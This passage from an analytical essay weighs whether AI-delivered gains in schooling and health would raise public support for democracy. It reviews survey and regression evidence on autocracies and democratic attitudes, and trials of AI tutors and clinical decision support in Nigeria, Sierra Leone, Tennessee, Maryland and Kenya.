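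One reason may be that the Chinese state uses universities to win the loyalty of educated people. Perry argues in *Higher Education and Authoritarian Resilience* that the more sophisticated autocracies fund and shape higher education for this purpose, as imperial China did by recruiting scholars into government. After the student-led protests of 1989, the Communist Party put more effort into political teaching and recruitment on campus. The share of undergraduates who were party members rose from 0.8% in 1990 to 3.8% in 2000. The politics textbooks that China introduced in high schools from 2004 were part of the same effort.

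### Fear, censorship and false answers

Rulers can also keep discontent from turning into organized opposition. China's government killed at least hundreds of people when it crushed the 1989 protests, but its everyday methods are less violent. In 2013, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors left much criticism of the government online but removed posts that might bring people together to act. Singapore's leaders have relied more on defamation suits against opponents, newspaper licensing and, since 2019, orders to correct statements that ministers consider false.

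These methods can work even if nobody likes the regime. If ten million people want free elections but each thinks almost nobody else does, no one will risk being the first to demand them. The economist Timur Kuran called giving a safe answer instead of a true one "preference falsification", and argued that it helped explain why eastern Europe's communist governments looked stable until 1989 and then collapsed within months. In such a country, development could change people's political preferences for decades without the change appearing in surveys or protests.

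Researchers can estimate how much people hide with a list experiment. They give half the respondents a list of harmless items and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same list with one sensitive item added. If the first group agree with 2.00 items on average and the second with 2.77, about 77% must agree with the sensitive item, though no one has revealed their own answer to it.

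*Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2023) reports a list experiment with 1,602 internet users in China in 2018. The list without the sensitive item named four groups, including neighbours and drug users, and respondents said how many of them they trusted.

| Opinion | Asked directly | List experiment | 95% confidence interval for the list experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the central government | 90% | 77% | 56% to 97% |
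| Trusts local government | 72% | 67% | 46% to 88% |
| Supports removing the president's term limit | 60% | 37% | 18% to 57% |

The last row leaves out people who gave a neutral answer to the direct question. Among those people, the list experiment put support at 44%.

List experiments are imprecise because each person's answer mixes the sensitive item with the others. The interval for trust in the central government includes 90%, so these figures alone can't show that people exaggerated their trust. The evidence is firmer that they exaggerated their support for ending the term limit, which had been the main legal barrier to Xi Jinping remaining president for life. Nicholson and Huang think that most people's trust in the government is real, but that many had reservations about this decision.

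*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) found more concealment in China, between 16 and 22 percentage points. It was most common among wealthy, urban, female and younger people. Nicholson and Huang also found that people with high incomes overstated their trust in government more than people with low incomes. This matters for modernization theory because direct surveys will overstate how much prosperity helps the regime if prosperous people have more to lose and so hide more.

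Concealment could also distort the studies of schooling, in either direction. More educated people may be more careful, which would hide some of their discontent, or more willing to complain, which would make it look as though school had changed their opinions. De Vera and colleagues doubt the second explanation because people affected by the 1986 law reported more trust in doctors and in Americans, rather than less trust in everyone.

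Self-censorship in surveys varies among autocracies. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021) compares how often people decline to answer questions about their government. In many autocracies, people declined no more often than in democracies, but self-censorship was higher where nobody could compete with the ruler in an election. By that measure, surveys are more trustworthy in Singapore than in China or the Gulf. But the method would miss people who give a safe answer instead of declining. New technology may make such people more common, since Karpa (2026) found that even subtle signs of digital surveillance can stop people from expressing political opinions.

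Asking about democracy instead of trust would not solve the problem. In China the safe answer may well be "yes", because the Communist Party says it already runs a democracy.

### Giving up power from a strong position

South Korea and Taiwan had censorship, secret police and impressive economic records too. In *From Development to Democracy* (2022), Dan Slater and Joseph Wong argue that rulers in both places allowed free elections partly because they expected to win them. Decades of growth had given the ruling parties organization, money and a record to campaign on. Warning signs, such as protests or falling support, then suggested their power had peaked, so reforming looked safer than waiting until they were weak.

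Later events fit the argument. Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang, ended martial law in 1987, won the first direct presidential election in 1996 with 54% of the vote, and held the presidency until 2000. In South Korea, the military government's candidate, Roh Tae-woo, won the free election of December 1987 with less than 37% of the vote because opposition voters split between two candidates.

But South Korea's rulers had motives besides confidence. Huge crowds had filled the streets in June 1987, the government was due to host the Olympics the next year, and the United States was urging it not to use the army. Slater and Wong count such pressure among the warning signs and claim that strong parties respond to it differently from weak ones. That claim is hard to test because rulers' confidence is easiest to identify after they have conceded.

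Slater and Wong, unlike Amodei, argue that growth made democracy less frightening to the people in power, whatever it did to everyone else's values. Their argument may also explain why China's leaders used force in 1989. The country was still poor, and the party had little reason to think it would survive a free election.

Singapore is the difficult case for this theory. Its ruling party is rich, well organized and popular enough that it would probably win a fair election, yet it has not allowed one. Slater and Wong would say that the party is strong enough to concede democracy but has not received a clear enough warning that its support is falling. That may be right, but their explanation would be more persuasive if they could say in advance how large a fall in the party's vote would count as a clear warning.

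### Exceptions, late arrivals or a sign of the conditions?

A few rich autocracies can't refute the tendency Lipset described, just as India, a poor democracy, can't. People discuss Singapore and Saudi Arabia because they stayed autocratic, so these cases can't show how often development leads to democracy. They do refute the stronger idea that every country democratizes once it is rich enough. Singapore's income per person is now several times what South Korea's was when it democratized in 1987.

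The claim that democracy is merely late in these countries is hard to test, because it gives no date by which democracy should arrive. Spain was still a dictatorship in 1974, shortly before it democratized, so it may be too soon to rule democracy out elsewhere. But Treisman links democratization to a ruler's departure, and these countries have had many departures. Singapore has replaced its prime minister three times since 1990, Saudi kings died in 2005 and 2015, and China's leadership has changed repeatedly since Mao. In each case a party or a royal family chose the successor and kept control. Treisman's pattern may therefore apply mainly to dictatorships that depend on one man, as Franco's did.

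These countries are better treated as evidence about when development leads to democracy. Development seems less likely to have that effect where the state doesn't need its people's taxes, where the middle class depends on the state for its living, and where a lasting organization can manage succession and recruit educated people. The Gulf monarchies fit this description closely. China fits much of it, and its adults still have far less schooling than adults in the other countries in the table.

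Singapore fits these explanations least well, since it has a large private economy, no oil, relatively strong courts and a ruling party with little to fear from fair elections. Explanations of a single case are easy to invent but almost impossible to test. Singapore already has most of what optimists expect AI to bring to poorer countries, including long lives, excellent schools and high incomes, so further gains in these would probably not change how it is governed.

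## Do democratic attitudes change how countries are governed?

A rise in support for democracy could change little in practice. People in an autocracy might come to want free elections and still not get them, and voters in a democracy might elect a leader who weakens free elections even though they want to keep them.

Lipset argued in 1959 that a stable democracy needs citizens who believe its institutions are the right ones for their society. The political scientist David Easton added that this belief helps protect a democracy in a crisis, because people who value democracy in principle will put up with a recession or a bad government, while people who value it only for its results may not. Most political scientists accepted the idea, but until recently they had tested it only by comparing a few dozen countries at a single point in time, and their results conflicted.

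### Does support keep democracies alive?

Claassen's *Does Public Support Help Democracy Survive?* (2019) uses a much larger record, the same yearly estimates of support for democracy in 135 countries that underlie his thermostat argument. A statistical model produced these estimates from 1,390 national surveys. It adjusts for some questions attracting more agreement than others and for the same question working differently across countries, and it fills in years without surveys. Claassen left out questions about satisfaction with democracy and tested satisfaction separately.

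In its simplest form, the test is:

democracy(i, t) = p × democracy(i, t−1) + q × democracy(i, t−2) + b × support(i, t−1) + controls + error,

where democracy is V-Dem's liberal democracy score, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Countries that are already democratic tend to have more supportive citizens, perhaps because democracy made them so. Including the two previous years' scores means that b measures whether support predicts a change from where the country already was. The controls include income, growth, oil and mineral revenue and how democratic the region is.

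The table shows how much the democracy score changes one year after support rises by one standard deviation of the national scores, with standard errors in brackets.

| Countries | Simple regression | With country fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.88 (0.37) |
| Democracies | 0.32 (0.11) | 0.81 (0.34) |
| Autocracies | 0.09 (0.21) | 0.92 (0.67) |

A quarter of a point is tiny, but each year's gain carries over into the next. If support stayed higher permanently, the total effect would be b / (1 − p − q) = 0.264 / (1 − 1.141 + 0.163), or about 12 points, which is three times the gap between South Korea and Taiwan in 2025. Only about half of that rise, 6.4 points, would happen within 30 years. The total effect is very sensitive to p and q. If their sum were 0.968 instead of 0.978, the total effect would fall to about 8 points.

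Even if these figures are right, the gains in attitudes that schooling might produce would make a country only slightly more democratic. In the example at the start, AI tutoring raised average support by 0.05 of the SD across individuals. National averages vary much less than individuals do. If the SD across countries is a third of the SD across individuals (an assumed figure), the tutoring would raise a country's average support by 0.15 of the SD across countries. After 30 years, the country would be about one point more democratic on a 100-point scale.

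Claassen concludes that public support for democracy helps democracies survive but doesn't help autocracies become democratic. His results support the first claim better than the second. With country fixed effects, the estimated effect is slightly larger in autocracies than in democracies, but it is too imprecise to be statistically significant. His data therefore can't show whether public opinion has no effect on autocrats or as much effect as it has on elected governments.

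Satisfaction with democracy had no detectable effect on later democracy in either kind of country. The effect of support stayed about the same size when he included both measures. A government that makes people more satisfied with how democracy is working may therefore do little to protect it.

### The dispute over measurement error

The support scores are estimates, and some are much more reliable than others. Even in South Africa, which pollsters visit more often than most countries, surveys measured support in only 12 of the 22 years from 1996 to 2017. For a year without a survey, the model might estimate a country's support at 0.4 when anything from 0.1 to 0.7 is plausible, but Claassen's regressions would treat the 0.4 as exact.

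Tai, Hu and Solt (2024), in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, repeated the analysis without that assumption. They drew many plausible versions of the support scores and of the democracy scores, which are also estimates. They then ran the same regressions on each version and combined the results, so that the conclusions reflected the uncertainty in both sets of scores. The effect of support was no longer statistically significant in any of the four main models, including the two that separate democracies from autocracies.

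Tai and colleagues added about a third more survey results, extending the record to 144 countries and up to 33 years. The margins of error shrank considerably, but the estimated effects also moved much closer to zero. That shift is the more damaging result, because if the effect were real and the original data merely too noisy to confirm it, better data should have made it clearer.

Their correction also removed the evidence for the thermostat argument, which holds that public support for democracy falls when democracy expands. Neither of the two best-known claims from these data currently has firm evidence behind it.

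This doesn't prove that public support is irrelevant. Tai and colleagues say that both claims "may well be true". Their method can hide a real effect, because the redrawn scores contain random noise unrelated to later events. A regression on yearly changes is also poorly suited to finding an influence that builds up over generations.

Support for democracy may matter only when people are also dissatisfied with how it performs. In 2011, Lingling Qi and Doh Chull Shin found that the share of people who held both attitudes predicted later democracy, although support alone did not. Their study compared countries at one moment, so it is only tentative evidence. If they are right, that would change how to interpret the schooling results. Secondary school in Zimbabwe made people more supportive of democracy and more critical of Mugabe's government, which is close to the combination Qi and Shin describe.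 Even so, Mugabe stayed in power until 2017, when the army removed him.

### Do values bring democracy about?

Inglehart and Welzel make a similar claim about self-expression values. In *The Role of Ordinary People in Democratization* (2008), they argue that democracy becomes effective when ordinary people acquire the resources and values to pressure elites. In an autocracy, people who prize freedom stop seeing the regime as legitimate and join movements against it. Suppressing these movements becomes harder until the regime can no longer sustain it. In a democracy, the same values lead people to defend the system, and politicians who grew up among these people tend to share their values.

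In *Democracy by demand?*, Dahlum and Knutsen reproduced the strong correlation behind this claim, using 58 countries. But the correlation depended on how they measured democracy. Inglehart and Welzel's preferred index multiplies Freedom House's score by a rating for control of corruption, so a less corrupt government counts as more democratic. When Dahlum and Knutsen used the Freedom House score alone, with a fuller set of controls, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

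The effect of values vanished on both measures when Dahlum and Knutsen added country fixed effects. In the dispute over income, the effect had also vanished with country fixed effects, but it returned with a different estimator, system GMM. Dahlum and Knutsen tried system GMM too and still found no effect of values. They also found no reliable evidence that these values helped autocracies become democratic or helped democracies last.

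The reverse relationship was much stronger. Countries with a longer history of democracy later had more widespread self-expression values. Germany may be an example. The Allies imposed democracy on West Germany after the Second World War, and around 1960 only 19% of people there said that most people can be trusted. In 2013, 45% of Germans said so. This rise in trust could have had many causes, but it clearly came after democracy was introduced.

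This study also has a measurement problem. The World Values Survey had completed only five rounds by 2009, and many countries had missed some of them, so Dahlum and Knutsen had to estimate most of the yearly values from other surveys and national statistics. Their method reproduced known survey results very accurately, but their test depends on when attitudes changed within each country, which is hard to estimate when surveys are years apart.

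In *Pitfalls in the Study of Democratization*, Welzel, Inglehart and Kruse (2016) object to the whole approach, arguing that ordinary panel regressions can't detect how democratization happens. They compare it to an earthquake, with tension building as values shift slowly under an unchanged regime, until the regime changes suddenly.

The concern about short records is reasonable. A century of data would show more democracy after values had shifted, even if the change came suddenly. Two decades of data would cover many countries only before the change. Treisman similarly found that development matters mainly after a long-serving leader departs, but he could identify the event that allowed the delayed change and check what followed. Without such an event, almost any stable autocracy with changing values could be counted as a country where the change hasn't happened yet.

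Some countries still don't fit the theory well. In Belarus, self-expression values spread considerably between 1990 and 2008, but the country did not democratize. The theory's defenders could reply that tension builds slowly and that it was too early to judge. Latvia is harder for them to explain. Self-expression values declined steeply in Latvia and rose slightly in Lithuania, yet democracy improved by the same amount in both countries. Dahlum and Knutsen think the prospect of joining the European Union mattered more, because it gave politicians in both a reason to accept democratic rules.

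They also point out that coups are the most common way for an autocracy to fall, and that a small group of officers can organize one far more easily than millions of citizens can organize a revolt. Portugal's path to democracy began with a coup in 1974. Spain and Chile became democracies largely through negotiations between elites. Public opinion may have influenced what the negotiators thought they could get away with, but this is hard to measure afterwards.

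### Recessions and coups

If public support cushions democracies, as Easton argued, it should matter most when something goes wrong. Acemoglu and colleagues tested this in an earlier version of their paper on how successful democracies build support. They found that when a bad economic shock hit, democracies with more public support had fewer coups, less political instability and steadier growth. Support made no similar difference in autocracies. Before the shock, these outcomes had followed similar trends in democracies with more and less support.

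They call these results "suggestive correlations", and their main finding shows why caution is necessary. If people support democracy because theirs has worked well, high support is partly a sign of competent government, and competent governments probably handle recessions better whatever the public thinks of democracy. To separate the effect of support from the effect of competence, researchers would need something that raised support without improving the government. Nobody has found a convincing example for a whole country.

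### When party loyalty wins

Citizens can protect democracy most directly by voting against politicians who threaten it. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested how many Americans would do this. They asked a nationally representative sample to choose who they would vote for from pairs of invented candidates. They randomly varied the candidates' parties, policies and personal details, and gave some candidates a position that violated a democratic principle, such as press freedom or fair elections.

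Graham and Svolik conclude that most voters are "partisans first and democrats only second". In their experiment, respondents chose between randomly paired candidates, and those who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7% of their vote share. But many of the pairs were unrealistic, for instance because both candidates came from the same party, and in pairs that resembled real elections the loss was only 3.5%. Just 13.1% of respondents would abandon their own party's candidate for violating democratic principles if that meant voting for the other party.

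The vast majority of respondents could tell democratic practices from undemocratic ones, so ignorance doesn't explain this. Democrats and Republicans were about equally inclined to punish the other side's candidates more than their own. Voters also punished candidates more severely for extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes than for attacks on democracy.

A simple model shows why polarization makes the problem worse. A voter at position x on a left–right scale dislikes candidates whose policies are far from x, and also dislikes undemocratic behaviour by an amount δ. If the candidate on the right, at position R, behaves undemocratically and the one on the left, at L, does not, the voter who is exactly undecided stands at

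(R + L) / 2 + δ / (2α(R − L)),

where α is how much voters care about policy. The second term is the stretch of the scale on which people who prefer the right-wing candidate's policies vote against him anyway. Take δ = 2 and α = 1, with invented positions on a scale from 0 to 10. If the candidates stand at 6 and 4, the stretch is 0.5 wide. If they stand at 8 and 2, it shrinks to about 0.17, although voters value democracy exactly as much as before. The experiment bore this out, as voters who saw little difference between the candidates' policies punished undemocratic behaviour at four times the rate of those who strongly favoured one of them.

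People may behave differently when the choice is real, so Graham and Svolik also studied a 2017 election for Montana's seat in the US House of Representatives. One of the two main candidates assaulted a journalist on the eve of the vote, after many people had cast absentee ballots. Graham and Svolik compared absentee votes with those cast on election day and found that only politically moderate precincts turned against him. Some voters may have seen the assault as a sign of bad character rather than an attack on the press, but in either case it did not turn heavily partisan precincts against him.

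Later work suggests that the result holds beyond one experiment, though the size of the penalty varies with the choice voters face. Scoggins (2022), in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?*, pooled similar experiments and found that voters reliably punish undemocratic behaviour on average, but warned that an important subset of contests differs from this average. In Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Identity, Partisanship, Polarization*, voters were more willing to overlook violations by candidates who offered the identity-related policies they wanted. A review, *Why do we vote for undemocratic politicians?* (2026), still treats voters' failure to punish such leaders as the problem to explain.

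Two recent European studies give more reason for hope. In Poland, where the government had weakened the courts and other checks on its power, *The demand side of democratic backsliding* (2025) found that voters more committed to liberal democratic norms punished violations more harshly, even after accounting for party loyalty. The optimistic case depends on this link between what people believe about democracy and how they vote. But these beliefs were not randomly assigned, so strengthening them in other people might not have the same effect.

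Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke (2025) repeated in Germany an American experiment that corrected people's mistaken beliefs about their political opponents. Participants became less willing to subvert democratic norms after learning how strongly supporters of rival parties were committed to democracy. Their average willingness fell from 0.25 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Measured in standard deviations, this is a larger shift than any plausible effect of a year of schooling on support for democracy. The experiment measured what people said, not how they voted, but it suggests that some people tolerate rule-breaking by their own side because they expect the other side to do it first. Better health or higher incomes would not obviously remove that fear.

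A loss of 3.5% can decide a close election, so democratic attitudes give politicians in competitive democracies some reason to follow the rules. This is the best-supported link between attitudes and government. It is plausible but unproven that a rise in a country's average support for democracy makes its democracy more likely to survive, since the strongest evidence for this did not hold up once researchers allowed for measurement error. The evidence is weakest for autocracies, where citizens cannot vote their rulers out and neither support for democracy nor self-expression values reliably predict a change of regime.

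## How large are AI's gains in health and education so far, and who receives them?

AI can affect support for democracy through schools or medicine only if it teaches people more or makes them healthier. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether it does. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review published in November, counts 52 studies that can separate generative AI's effect on schooling from other causes, up from 20 in the March edition. The reviewers still call the evidence sparse.

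### What students learned

The best-known early trial, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), studied secondary students in Nigeria who practised English with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in twelve 90-minute after-school sessions guided by teachers. They scored 0.31 standard deviations (SD) higher than the comparison group on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.23 SD higher in English alone. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the 18 additional hours with a teacher. Also, only about half of the eligible students volunteered to take part.

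Later trials were larger, and their results vary widely. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers maths classes in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed American middle schools for two years. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) tested an AI tutor at the University of Maryland.

| Students | Length | What they used | Effect on scores or grades (SD) | Source |
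|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers from nine schools, Nigeria | 6 weeks | Copilot, after school | +0.23 (English) | De Simone and colleagues |
| 1,763 students aged 13 or older, Sierra Leone | 8 weeks | Gemini, in half of maths lessons | +0.26 | Google |
| Students behind in maths at 18 schools, Tennessee | 2 school years | Khan Academy with an AI tutor | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | Oreopoulos and Low |
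| 2,379 university students, Maryland | 1 semester | An AI tutor built into the course | −0.37 | Liu and colleagues |

The Sierra Leone trial makes a fairer comparison than the Nigerian one because Gemini replaced ordinary lessons instead of adding to them, and teachers in both groups had the same training. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and ran the exams. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of normal progress in low- and middle-income countries, a large figure mainly because students there typically advance by only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD a year. According to the AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record their trials, data collection ended five days after the lessons did, so the tests couldn't measure how much students would remember a year later.

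For comparison, the Kenyan scholarship, which did not measurably change support for democracy, raised test scores by 0.21 SD.

In Tennessee, students practised maths on the Khan Academy website with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints and withholds answers. Their gains were about as large as earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI, perhaps because they made little use of the tutor. According to message logs, almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The students' gains probably came from practising more.

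When people engage with an AI tutor, it can teach about as well as a person. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring among 2,383 people answering questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. One AI tutor cost about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a smaller British trial in which Google and the maths platform Eedi had human tutors check an AI model's messages before sending them. The 165 students did at least as well with this arrangement as with human tutors alone. Both studies measured tutoring sessions that someone had already started, which mostly didn't happen in Tennessee.

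Low use is an old problem with educational software. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use a product as much as its makers recommend. Among 6,000 students in Arizona who had an AI maths tutor called Goblins, only 6% used it for half an hour a week. Half solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less. But nobody assigned students to use it more, so the more motivated students may have scored higher anyway.

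The Maryland trial is the clearest warning that AI can reduce learning. Fifteen of 30 instructors, chosen at random, added an AI tutor to their courses. Among sections of the same course, students with the tutor got lower grades, and their activity on the course website fell by 0.90 SD. They may have used the tutor instead of doing the work that would have taught them the material. The loss across all courses was smaller (0.29 SD) and could be due to chance. With only 30 instructors, a few unusually good or strict ones could also affect the result.

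Oreopoulos and Low cite an earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with a similar lesson. High-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam without it. A version restricted to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. The tool's design therefore matters a great deal, and students who use an ordinary chatbot at home have the unrestricted kind.

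AI's biggest advantage is its price. The Tennessee programme cost about $15 per student per year. Good human tutoring raises scores by roughly 0.3 SD but often costs several thousand dollars. At an assumed $3,000, human tutoring raises scores by 0.01 SD for every $100 spent, compared with about 0.47 SD for the Tennessee programme. A poor country could afford the Tennessee programme but not human tutoring, even if most of the programme's gain comes from the practice exercises.

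### What happened to patients

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI Consult, an assistant built on an OpenAI model. The assistant checks clinicians' notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians used an early version in only about 60% of visits, so Penda redesigned it to appear automatically.

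*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI system that supports clinical decisions. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do in richer countries. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days, for example because symptoms persisted, for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI system and 2.0% of the others.

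The raw rates are slightly misleading because the two groups of clinicians saw very different shares of the patients at each of the 16 clinics. At one clinic, clinicians with AI saw 329 of the 353 patients. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 45% fall to an 8% rise. That range is equivalent to between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. One of the researchers told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference (*This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026).

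Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and judged the clinicians' written diagnoses and treatment plans better when the clinician had AI. But the researchers found no improvement in antibiotic prescribing or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure, and clinicians with AI identified slightly fewer people at risk of diabetes. Like the students in Tennessee, the clinicians often didn't use the help they had. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, the reviewers rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate or mostly so, yet clinicians followed it fully in only about 20% of cases.

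The AI cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, so a clinic might reasonably adopt it even if the benefit to patients is small.

Trials of mental health chatbots have measured larger benefits. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports that chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.40 SD across ten studies with 1,301 people, but had no effect on anxiety. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pools 11 trials and puts the reduction in depression symptoms at 0.46 SD, with an interval from a fall of 1.02 to a rise of 0.10. An older analysis, summarized in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, found a short-term rise in well-being of 0.27 SD, though most of its 32 studies lasted eight weeks or less.

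Much of this evidence comes from chatbots that follow a script. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* found a modest effect on depression for scripted chatbots but no robust evidence of one for chatbots built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The newer systems may well work better, but at the end of 2025 the trials were still too small to tell.

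### From a discovery to a longer life

None of these trials tests Amodei's larger forecasts of cures and rapid growth. A promising molecule found by AI still has to work in people, and most drugs that enter human trials fail. Then a regulator has to approve it, a company has to make enough of it, and somebody has to pay for it. The patient has to reach a clinician who recognizes the disease and then take the drug, perhaps for decades.

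Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug halves the risk of dying from a disease. If clinicians diagnose half the people who have the disease, half of those diagnosed can get the drug, and 80% of those who can get it take it properly, then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20% of patients take it properly. Deaths from the disease fall by 10% rather than 50%.

HIV treatment is an example of the delay. Doctors in rich countries had effective combination treatment by 1996, but at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving it, out of more than four million who needed it. The main obstacle was cost rather than science. Prices then fell and donors paid for treatment on a huge scale, which saved millions of lives.

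Amodei expects AI to speed up clinical trials, partly because a drug that works very well is easier to prove effective. That is plausible for a cure but less so for a drug that prevents dementia, since researchers would have to wait years to see who became ill.

AI could also help clinicians use existing medicines better. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Better decisions by clinicians might prevent some of these deaths. Preventing the other 40% requires clinics that people can get to, and sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

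### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The share was 28.8% in the generally richer "Global North" and 16.2% in the "Global South". This gap of 12.6 percentage points was up from 12.1 in the previous quarter, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). The northern share was about 1.8 times the southern one in both quarters, so poorer countries kept pace proportionally but did not catch up.

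AI use is highest in the United Arab Emirates, at about 70%, and Singapore, at 64%, both rich autocracies. In the United States, it is 33%. But use rose most in the second quarter in South Korea, a democracy, where it went from 37.1% to 40.6%.

These are rough estimates. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft uses anonymous data on the use of its own products and adjusts for people who use other devices. Errors are likely to be largest where few people own a computer. The figures also don't distinguish between someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and someone who learns algebra from one.

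Nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing they would need to use AI, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Language is a separate barrier. In countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text for models to learn from, AI use is lower than incomes and internet access would predict. This barrier can shrink without new infrastructure. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to models getting better at Asian languages.

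Shared equipment can overcome some of the remaining barriers. Students in Sierra Leone worked in pairs on shared devices, and Oreopoulos and Low describe a Ghanaian trial in which a WhatsApp-based maths tutor raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations.

AI use also differs within countries. In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2025, about half of American college graduates had used ChatGPT, compared with about one in five Americans with a high school education or less.

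### Do people who are already ahead gain most?

In Sierra Leone, students who started out ahead in maths gained more from using Gemini. The benefit grew by 0.195 standard deviations (SD) for each SD by which a student was ahead at the start. A student who started one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below gained almost nothing (about 0.06 SD). Google suspects that low motivation and weak reading held back the students who were behind, and says that more capable AI won't fix this by itself. In Maryland, the estimated losses were larger among students whose parents had not been to university.

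AI tutoring doesn't inevitably favor students who already have advantages, but preventing this takes deliberate design. In a Taiwanese programming course where everyone had the same AI tutor, some students received practice problems chosen to suit them instead of a fixed sequence. Beginners and students from less elite schools benefited more from the tailored problems, The Hechinger Report found. In Arizona, the AI tutor Goblins seemed to reach students who are often hard to engage, including those still learning English, perhaps because they could talk to it in Spanish and other languages.

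An average gain doesn't show who receives it. If a fifth of students gain 0.5 SD and the rest gain nothing, the average rises by 0.1 SD, the same as if every student gained 0.1 SD. These two outcomes could have very different political effects, particularly if the fifth who gain already support democracy.

### What "broadly shared" would require

AI's benefits are broadly shared in a country if most people, including most of the poorer and less educated half, learn more or live longer, healthier lives than they would have without AI. The poorer half should gain at least about as much as the richer half. The gains should last for years and outweigh what people lose to AI, such as wages. To be broadly shared across the world, the benefits must meet these conditions in most poor countries as well as rich ones.

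Meeting this standard would require electricity, devices and models that work in local languages, all at prices that poor families or their governments can afford. It would also require enough teachers and clinicians to get people to use the tools. No trial has yet shown gains like these across a whole country.

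## Would gains delivered by AI change attitudes as earlier gains did?

The trials of AI in schools and clinics measured test scores and symptoms, not political attitudes. An estimate of AI's effect on support for democracy therefore has to start from how earlier gains in health and education affected that support, then adjust for how gains delivered by AI differ.

### A rough estimate

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. In the surveys used in Acemoglu and colleagues' work on successful democracies, people who had completed secondary school scored about 0.20 standard deviations (SD) higher on support for democracy than people who had not. Suppose schooling causes 30% of this gap, and family background and personality explain the rest. If AI tutors gave everyone who had not completed secondary school an equivalent education, support among these people would rise by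 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06 SD. If they made up half of the population, average support would rise by 0.03 SD. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions, in a country where 64% of people initially prefer democracy.

| Share of the gap that schooling causes | Share of people who gain | Rise among those who gain (SD) | Average rise (SD) | New share preferring democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
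| 0% | Half | 0 | 0 | 64.0% |
| 30% | A quarter | 0.06 | 0.015 | 64.6% |
| 30% | Half | 0.06 | 0.03 | 65.1% |
| 60% | Half | 0.12 | 0.06 | 66.2% |
| 100% | Half | 0.20 | 0.10 | 67.7% |

Even if schooling caused the whole gap, the share would rise by less than four points.

The 30% is a guess informed by two studies, neither of which measured support for democracy. Simon's comparison of British siblings left at most 30% of the estimated effect of a degree on cultural attitudes, and the Swedish reform could explain at most about a third of the gap in voting. The true share could also be higher than any in the table, because the Kenyan scholarship experiment showed that a raw gap can be much smaller than education's actual effect.

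The European schooling reforms had almost no effect on support in principle, but this doesn't contradict an effect of 0.06 SD from a secondary education. If a secondary education takes five years and each year counts equally, the 0.6 years that the average reform added would raise support by 0.06 × 0.6 / 5, or about 0.007 SD. Österman and Robinson's range for reforms by democracies is too wide to distinguish that from zero, running from about −0.08 to 0.09 SD if one SD is 0.6 points on their scale.

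Ten years of successful democracy raise support by 0.04 to 0.08 SD, measured on the same scale as the 0.20 gap. By this estimate, a secondary education would raise a person's support as much as roughly 8 to 15 years of living in a successful democracy. But the tutoring would help only people who lack that schooling, while a successful democracy affects everyone who lives in it. Averaged over the whole population, the tutoring would raise support less than ten years of successful democracy would.

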